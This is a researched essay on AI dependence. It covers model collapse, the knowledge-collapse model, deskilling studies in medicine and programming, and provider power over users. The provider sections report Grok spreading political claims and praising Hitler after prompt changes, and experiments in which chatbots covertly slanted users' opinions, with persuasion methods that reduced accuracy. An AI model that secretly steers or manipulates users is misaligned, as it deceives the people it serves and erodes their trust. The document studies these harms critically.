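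Qiu and colleagues looked for this loop in about 838,000 conversations on a website that offered access to ChatGPT. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, though, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. They call the evidence early-stage. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became less accurate.

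### Model collapse

In a related loop called model collapse, models can deteriorate when they train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly generates 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents would not learn that the disease exists.

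Acemoglu and colleagues compare their result to model collapse, but the mechanisms differ. Their AI averages beliefs without error, so the final belief always lies between people's original estimates. In model collapse, chance omissions and training errors build up, and later models can produce claims that were in nobody's data.

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that it is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, can happen with even a small proportion of it, and is generally irreversible. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all their earlier data in every round, which they don't. They also found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled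 by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The team that ran it called this collapse because they counted any rise in error, while another team saw the same result as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Keeping the original data helps, but theorists dispute how much. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a standard training method avoids collapse under common assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that models may need fresh human data in every round. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. That would hold developers back, but it is much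 milder than a model becoming useless.

Leading models show no general collapse so far. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes an internet increasingly saturated with synthetic text, yet Kaplan reported that Anthropic's pretraining loss has kept falling. However, an average can hide worse performance on rare material, which includes much of what local groups know. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues consider that decline in rare material a real threat.

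*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a comparison of one model with many. Hodel and West divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, they trained each model on its share and had it generate new text, then pooled, shuffled and divided the new text again. They then measured how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text.

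The single model did best at first because it had the most data to learn from. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best. With a larger version of one of the models, the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round helped the single model most but barely changed the best number.

These models had at most about 350 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and ten rounds with little or no real data is harsher than normal practice. The text was also divided at random, so no model specialised in a topic. Each model kept training on text that the others had written, so the experiment supports having several different models that exchange what they produce. This is closer to a scientific community than to a set of separate local AIs.

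## Do people who rely on AI lose the ability to judge for themselves?

People who can get a good answer from AI have less reason to work one out themselves, so they may learn less. This could cause three separate losses. A doctor may become worse at spotting disease unaided. A hospital may become unable to run without AI, even if each of its doctors is as skilled as before. And the shared knowledge in textbooks, journals and public forums may go out of date because fewer people add to it.

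### How good advice can erode shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a February 2026 theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, models the loss of shared knowledge. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, an engineer who tracks down a rare software bug fixes her own system and also learns something other engineers could use.

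She benefits from the repair, but nearly all the benefit of the general lesson goes to other people, a side effect economists call an externality. Because she ignores that benefit to others when deciding how hard to study, an AI that gives good advice about her own system reduces her effort. General knowledge increases it, since the more she understands about software, the more she gains from examining her own.

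General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If $X_t$ is its precision in period $t$, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+\lambda E_t}+\Sigma^2$$

where $E_t$ is everybody's total effort, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Without effort, $1/X$ grows in every period and general knowledge shrinks towards zero.

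The table applies the paper's equations to one set of illustrative values (in the paper's notation, α = 1.2, σ⁻² = 1, λ_I = 5, λ_G·I = 100, Σ² = 0.25 and ΔX = 1). At these values, a 1% fall in the reward for studying reduces effort by about 5%. Each row shows where a society with plenty of general knowledge eventually settles. Welfare is the chance of being right about both matters, minus the burden of effort.

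| Right about own case without studying | Effort (no AI = 100) | Right about general matters | Right about own case | Right about both | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 100 | 92% | 79% | 73% | 0.67 |
| 78% | 44 | 90% | 82% | 73% | 0.71 |
| 84% | 8 | 78% | 85% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 87% | 0 | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0 |

With moderately accurate AI, people decide as well as before with less than half the effort. More accurate advice leaves them slightly worse off than they were without AI, because they lose more in general knowledge than they gain in knowledge of their own cases. Just below a tipping point of about 86% accuracy, people are still right about general matters half the time. Beyond it, general knowledge disappears, because having less of it makes studying less worthwhile, which reduces it further.

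No individual could prevent this by studying harder, because one person's contribution is too small to matter. Better AI also makes it harder to recover from a shock. With AI that is 84% accurate, general knowledge would vanish if a shock left people right about general matters less than about 17% of the time. Without AI, that threshold is below 1%.

The tipping point exists only if effort is very responsive, falling by more than 4% for each 1% fall in the reward for studying. The paper doesn't estimate how responsive effort actually is. If effort is less responsive, general knowledge still declines as advice improves, but it disappears only as the advice approaches perfection.

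### A cap on accuracy

As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator add noise to AI's advice on individual cases. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first impose a temporary moratorium on such advice to make people study again, then permanently cap its accuracy. In the example, the best cap is close to the 78% row.

This would be hard to justify to a patient who receives worse advice today so that future doctors know more. The regulator would also have to know where the tipping point is, which nobody has measured. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could run it without the added noise.

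MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, says other policies to reduce reliance on AI may also work, and recommends better pooling of what people learn through public forums, professional networks and open repositories. Unlike a cap, pooling doesn't require anyone to make AI worse. But the AI accuracy that a very large community can tolerate rises only with the logarithm of its size, so better pooling may not keep up with better AI.

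### Would everybody stop learning?

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model consists of identical people who each live for one period. Real societies include older experts who teach, write and check other people's work for the sake of their apprentices or their reputation. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies keep providing for others after their childbearing years. AI advice doesn't remove these experts' reason to contribute, so even a few would keep general knowledge above zero.

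This is mathematically correct, since any steady inflow rules out complete collapse. But a small inflow might sustain only a little knowledge. The supply of experts may also shrink. A retired engineer who writes guides for beginners probably learned the trade by fixing bugs for a living, and a generation that has AI fix its bugs may produce fewer such engineers.

People also study out of curiosity, for status or to pass exams. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that long compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less responsive and so can remove the tipping point. Their assumption fits a surgeon less well than it fits someone who learns only enough tax law to file a return.

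In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer thinks the problem is older than AI. He suggests that skilled trades in Britain have already suffered a knowledge collapse, partly because employers gain little from training workers who can take their skills elsewhere. He proposes public institutions that reward people for checking and sharing knowledge.

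A more serious objection is that AI can make discoveries. Acemoglu and colleagues point to new algorithms for multiplying matrices and to systems that prove theorems, and show that a steady flow of such discoveries prevents complete collapse. However, they assume this flow stays the same as AI advice improves. Suppose that, in the 87% row of the table, AI research supplied as much general knowledge as people do in the 78% row. Without studying, people would then be right about general matters 90% of the time. They would be right about both matters 78% of the time, which is more often than in any row of the table. The warning therefore applies mainly to fields where new knowledge comes from practitioners' experience and a computer can't easily check an answer.

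### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that individuals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI.

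Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so some other change at the centres could explain the drop. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

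A Norwegian trial did not confirm that doctors become worse at finding polyps on their own after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

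Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have got used to waiting for its prompts, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. But their trial could have missed a small lasting change, because they counted polyps by size instead of confirming adenomas in a laboratory, and some of the less experienced doctors performed few colonoscopies in the last phase.

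### Learning a skill with AI

Unlike experienced doctors, who already have a skill to lose, beginners who rely on AI may never acquire one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. In a quiz taken without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper reports 17%. They did not work significantly faster with the assistant either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

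Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
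| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

According to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, the group without AI averaged 67%, so the programmers who used AI to understand the library did about as well as that group. However, the programmers chose how to use AI, and more motivated or capable people may have chosen to ask for explanations. The groups are also tiny.

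*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a larger trial by Bastani and colleagues, which tested two versions of an AI with high-school pupils. Access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised pupils' grades in maths practice by 48% but lowered their grades in exams taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without harming exam results.

Relying on AI may harm people's motivation as well as their knowledge. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI, but then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people who get instant answers come to expect them, though the trials measured the drop straight after a short session, which doesn't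 show that the effect lasts.

### Gains that remain when the AI is gone

Some experiments have found that using AI improved people's later work without it. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months. According to The Signal, a newsletter, the trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 firms, and those who had used AI later scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others on a task without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did better than about 63% of the lawyers in the other group.

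Senior lawyers benefited, scoring 0.45 standard deviations higher. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the AI group was twice the size of the control group partly to meet Google's goals for acquiring users, so Google, a party to the trial, had a commercial interest in the tool.

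Beginners can benefit too. In a University of Minnesota trial described by Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start or only to edit their final work. Students who used AI early, to help summarise the law, then applied the law better without AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. When all the students used AI to revise their work, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse, according to the abstract quoted by Centennial Man (2026). Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work.

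These trials lasted months at most. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users who scored one standard deviation higher on these habits gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. The difference was not significant among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among users who started using the site in the AI era and reached the main university contest, those who shifted more towards these habits were on teams that scored higher there, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

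Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice for them and keep those who use it to practise better. There could also be other explanations, since programmers who are simply improving solve more problems at the first attempt too. Still, the result agrees with the experiments, in which people kept or gained skill when they did the difficult part themselves.

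### Does it matter if AI does the work better?

Yao argues that people need expertise where AI is absent or makes mistakes, but accepts that losing a routine skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. Distributed judgement also needs expertise, because someone has to notice a wrong answer before anyone can contest it. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap between their two groups on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work.

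People can also have a skill and not use it. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI's limitations. A test without AI would not reveal this problem. To find it, an employer would have to give staff some wrong AI answers and count how many they catch.

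### Institutions that can't go back

An institution can lose the ability to work without AI even if no individual loses skill. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez describes, AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44% while increasing the number of cancers found. A clinic that cut its readers' hours by the same share would need 79% more hours (1 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.79) to return to the old method. Its remaining readers might be excellent, but it would have too few of them if the AI failed or its provider withdrew it.

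Institutions also need a supply of future experts. Fortune (2025) reports that the law firm Quinn Emanuel has "inverted" the way it prepares cases. Junior lawyers there used to spend days researching memos that senior colleagues then drew on. Cline (2026) argues in *Who learns to think like a lawyer* that this kind of slow research gives lawyers a mental map of how cases relate, which reviewing finished text doesn't provide. If so, a firm could do excellent work for a decade and then find nobody ready to replace its retiring partners. This concern is plausible but will take years to test. The sharp division among junior patent lawyers suggests that some would still develop the necessary judgement.

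The most direct test of an institution's resilience is an AI outage. Yao cites a call-centre study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, during outages of the AI assistant, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. But call-centre work is fairly repetitive, and the staff were all still there. An outage would be much worse for a company that had replaced its staff.

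### Fewer public answers

Shared knowledge can decline while individuals and institutions do well. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, has fallen since ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues as strong evidence that people left because they could ask AI instead. They also cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

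Less activity doesn't necessarily mean that less new knowledge appears. The public loses knowledge when someone solves a new problem in a private conversation with AI and never writes it up, but not when a thousand beginners ask a chatbot a question that Stack Overflow answered years ago. The figures also depend partly on what researchers count. Yao cites a 2026 study by Shan and Qiu, who found that access to ChatGPT led Stack Overflow users to give more answers, but shorter ones. The knowledge-collapse model predicts that people will collectively know less than they did, but none of these studies measures whether this is true of programmers or encyclopedia readers.

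### Open models and dependence

In the knowledge-collapse model, the mechanism depends on how accurate the AI's advice is, not on who owns the AI or whether its weights are public. A student who copies an essay from a downloaded model learns as little as one who copies it from ChatGPT. Open models could speed up the decline in effort by making good advice cheaper and more widely available.

Open-weight models may not help to pool knowledge. When an engineer solves a new problem with a closed model, the provider may be able to learn from the conversation, though the public can't. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody else learns anything unless she publishes the solution.

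Open weights give institutions more control over how people use AI. A school could set up its own model to give hints instead of answers without waiting for a provider to offer that option, although pupils could still use another model at home. A hospital that ran a model on its own computers would be less likely to lose access suddenly, so its doctors would need to work unaided less often. They would still have to recognise when the model was wrong.

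## What can a provider do to people who depend on its model?

When a hospital uses a closed model, the provider decides when to change it, a decision the hospital would make itself if it ran a model on its own computers. The provider can also steer the model's answers, make them worse or cut off the hospital's access. The harm depends largely on whether users notice and how easily they can leave.

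### Steering the answers

The quickest way to steer a model is through its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation, which users normally don't see. A provider can rewrite these instructions in minutes for all its users at once. Changing the model's training takes longer but leaves no text that anyone could read or leak. A provider can also influence which web pages the model draws on when it searches.

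A 2025 incident with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed how fast a new instruction takes effect. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For several hours, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish its system prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

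A provider can control the whole prompt and still be poor at predicting its effects. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI then removed the instruction. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said the changes to the prompt seemed to have encouraged the model to reproduce toxic content.

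Users noticed both incidents quickly because the answers were so strange. A slant that appears only in answers to relevant questions would be much harder to spot. Publishing the system prompt helps, but users can't easily confirm that the provider is using the published version, and they can't learn from the prompt how the model was trained.

Governments can also require providers to steer their models' answers. China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, which *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists among the country's AI rules, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration of China reviews models before they reach the public, according to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026). A provider can comply by filtering answers on its website, training the model to avoid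 certain subjects, or both. Users are less likely to notice that a fluent answer leaves out one side of a dispute than that a chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989.

### How far a chatbot can change opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale. When models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, opinions moved 8.3 points further than in a control group. When models were told to supply facts and evidence, the difference was 10.6 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

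Post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a trained model behaves, could matter more for persuasion than the model's size. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o. Giving models information about the person added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

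Others can build persuasive AI from a model that runs on a laptop, so a large provider has no monopoly on it. But the provider does have an audience that already consults its model every day.

The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a provider slants an assistant that people use for other things. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everybody. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in conversations about jobs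 or personal finances.

The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about universal basic income moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a simple question of whether people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret instructions shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open argument shifted it by 21.

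The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of participants with the slanted assistant had seen it mention UBI. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to every participant's home page, which raised the figure to 60%. If the instructions had no effect on the other 40%, the average effect on those who saw UBI mentioned was about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still far below the effect of an open argument.

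An earlier test with the same participants had a larger effect. Velez and colleagues paid them to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden steering probably works best on subjects that users raise themselves, such as the candidates in the weeks before an election. The UBI experiment is good evidence that a provider can't easily insert politics into everyday conversations, but weaker evidence about the effect of slanted answers to political questions.

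Telling people about a possible slant weakens its effect. In experiments described in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive if they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. But ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and argue for the consensus view, so warnings can make people resist accurate answers as well as slanted ones. And if a slant were well hidden, nobody would know to warn people about it.

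### Weakening the service

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In a paragraph quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic disclosed that the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, including designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Users would receive a notice when Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards took effect, but the new limits would "not be visible to the user".

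Anthropic listed several ways to weaken an answer without refusing the request. It could alter the prompt before the model processed it, fine-tune a small part of the model to perform worse on these tasks, or use steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures don't measure how much weaker the answers would be.

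A customer would have trouble detecting such a change, because models give good and bad answers to similar requests anyway. Suppose a model's success rate on a company's tasks falls from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.8-0.7)^2}\approx 290$$

comparable tasks from before the change and another 290 from after it. Few customers keep such records, and their tasks change over time too. The provider can make the same comparison across millions of requests.

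Konwinski describes the policy as aimed at people who seemed to be using Claude to train competing systems. The system card defined the target by what a request was about, so an academic with no product to sell could also have triggered the policy. In the revised version, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. It adds that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service.

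Researchers objected to the policy within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who said Anthropic would widen its lead by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic's stated safety concern and its commercial interest both favoured the policy, so outsiders had no good way to tell which had mattered more.

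Anthropic dropped the secrecy a day after the release. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, while invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. It called choosing invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Since then, the Claude apps have passed such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. Software that calls Fable directly gets a refusal with a reason unless its developer has chosen a fallback.

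The restriction itself stayed, although Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Konwinski's main objection also still applies. He minds Anthropic's bad decision less than the fact that it "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Publicity worked quickly, but only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. Otherwise, customers might have taken months to find out.

Providers also make smaller changes that customers notice only as a drop in quality. Earlier in 2026, according to Goldman, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that made it worse.

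### Retiring a model

A provider can also remove a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Some users had become attached to its manner, and others had built their work around it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

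Providers have practical reasons to retire old models, because each one they keep running takes up chips and staff time. But a newer model that is better on average may still cause problems for a particular customer. If a clinic has spent months checking that a model summarises its letters correctly, it has to check the replacement too, even if the new model scores well on public tests.

### Cutting off access

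In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies from using its services if they were more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. The ban applied wherever the company operated, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could lose access to Claude even though Anthropic serves Singapore. Anthropic argued that such owners could be forced by governments to hand over data, and could use Claude to improve rival models through distillation.

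Governments can also make a provider withdraw its models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

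The US government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the order gave no specific details, and that the one technique the company had reviewed found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use a transparent process set out in law.

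The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to test its future frontier models. Customers lost the best model for 19 days but could still use Opus 4.8, so most had worse service rather than a complete interruption. No study seems to have measured how much this harmed them.

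Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Bove reports that this followed the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed that one part of the government now treated Anthropic as too dangerous for its own use, while another considered its models too dangerous for foreigners. Switching to another American provider might not have protected foreign customers for long, because Washington also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

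Some interruptions are accidents. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026, and some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini (Kapoor, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*). Simultaneous failures make a second provider less useful as a backup. Suppose two services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a cloud company they both use, the overlap rises to more than four and a half hours.

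### What losing access costs

The best measurement comes from Italy, which blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023 over data protection. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used public activity on the software site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. During the ban, Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others, equivalent to losing about one and a quarter days of work out of 20. Their use of new programming languages, which Bonabi and colleagues treat as a sign of learning, fell by 8.4%.

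An earlier study of the same ban, by Kreitmeir and Raschky, found no significant overall effect. It found that less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that novices lost the most output. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four days before the ban began with the four days after. Bonabi and colleagues covered four months and argue that a few days are too short to judge software projects, which go through repeated cycles of writing, testing and review. The number of contributions on GitHub is also a poor measure of their quality, so the disagreement about novices is unresolved.

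A similar ban would probably do more harm now than either study found. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, and few companies had reorganised their work around it.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent but small study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without AI models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants postponed or abandoned some tasks and accepted lower standards in others. One said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Some participants also understood their work better or got more useful help from colleagues than they had from AI. But unlike a company in the middle of an outage, all the participants had volunteered and knew when they could use AI again.

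### Why customers stay

Economists use the term "switching costs" for the time, money and risk involved in leaving a provider. One source of these costs is accumulated context, the history and corrections that make an assistant useful to a particular person. Users can move some of this context to a rival, although Stanger writes that they can't. Velez and colleagues asked participants to have their existing assistant write a summary of their preferences, which the new service then used. But a summary loses detail, and its contents depend on the old provider's model. Rules on portability could make such transfers more complete.

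Switching models takes companies additional work. Their programmers have usually adjusted instructions and software to how one model behaves, and have to test everything again with another. Their staff have learned which tasks the old model does well and which of its answers to check, and have to learn this again for the new one. If employees can no longer do the work unaided, the company can't manage without AI during the switch.

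The more it costs customers to switch, the worse a provider can treat them before they leave. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for a model, and moving to an equally good one would cost $60,000 in testing and retraining. If the company plans two years ahead, moving pays off only if the new service is worth over $2,500 a month more to it (60,000 ÷ 24). The current provider could raise its price by almost 25%, or let quality fall by an equivalent amount, without giving the company a financial reason to leave. New customers don't face this switching cost, so a provider that wants to keep growing has to offer them a better deal, and it has to give existing customers the same deal unless it can set different terms for each group.

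### What restrains providers

Competition protects customers best from harm they can see. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would need to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to make users leave. Competition protects customers much less from a small drop in quality that takes hundreds of tasks to detect. It also can't help much when one government gives orders to several providers.

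Contracts can require notice before a provider changes or retires a model, and large customers are best placed to negotiate this. Cloud contracts typically compensate for outages with a credit towards future bills, which may be worth far less than the business the customer lost. They commonly excuse a provider that stops its service because of a government order. Customers may also take on new duties. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of users, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

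Laws against misleading consumers could cover a provider that secretly weakens or steers its model, but somebody would first have to find evidence of it. Requiring providers to disclose such changes would help more, because customers would not each have to run a statistical test to detect them. Providers could do this without revealing how a safeguard works. Anthropic, for example, currently notifies users that a safeguard has acted without explaining how to get around it.

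### Which of these powers a downloaded model removes

The table assumes that people run the downloaded model on their own machines with software they control.

| Provider's power | What the download removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through hidden instructions | The provider can no longer add any; the user writes the system prompt. | An application built on the model can add hidden instructions of its own. |
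| Steering through training | Nothing at first, though the user can retrain the model. | Any slant already in the weights. |
| Weakening or changing the service | The provider can't alter the copy. | Weaknesses that the developer built in before publishing it. |
| Retiring the model | The copy keeps working. | The user has to maintain it and may get no fixes or improvements. |
| Bans by country or owner | The provider can't switch off the copy. | It can withhold later versions, and the law or a licence can still restrict use. |
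| Outages | The provider's failures no longer matter. | The user's own machines can fail. |

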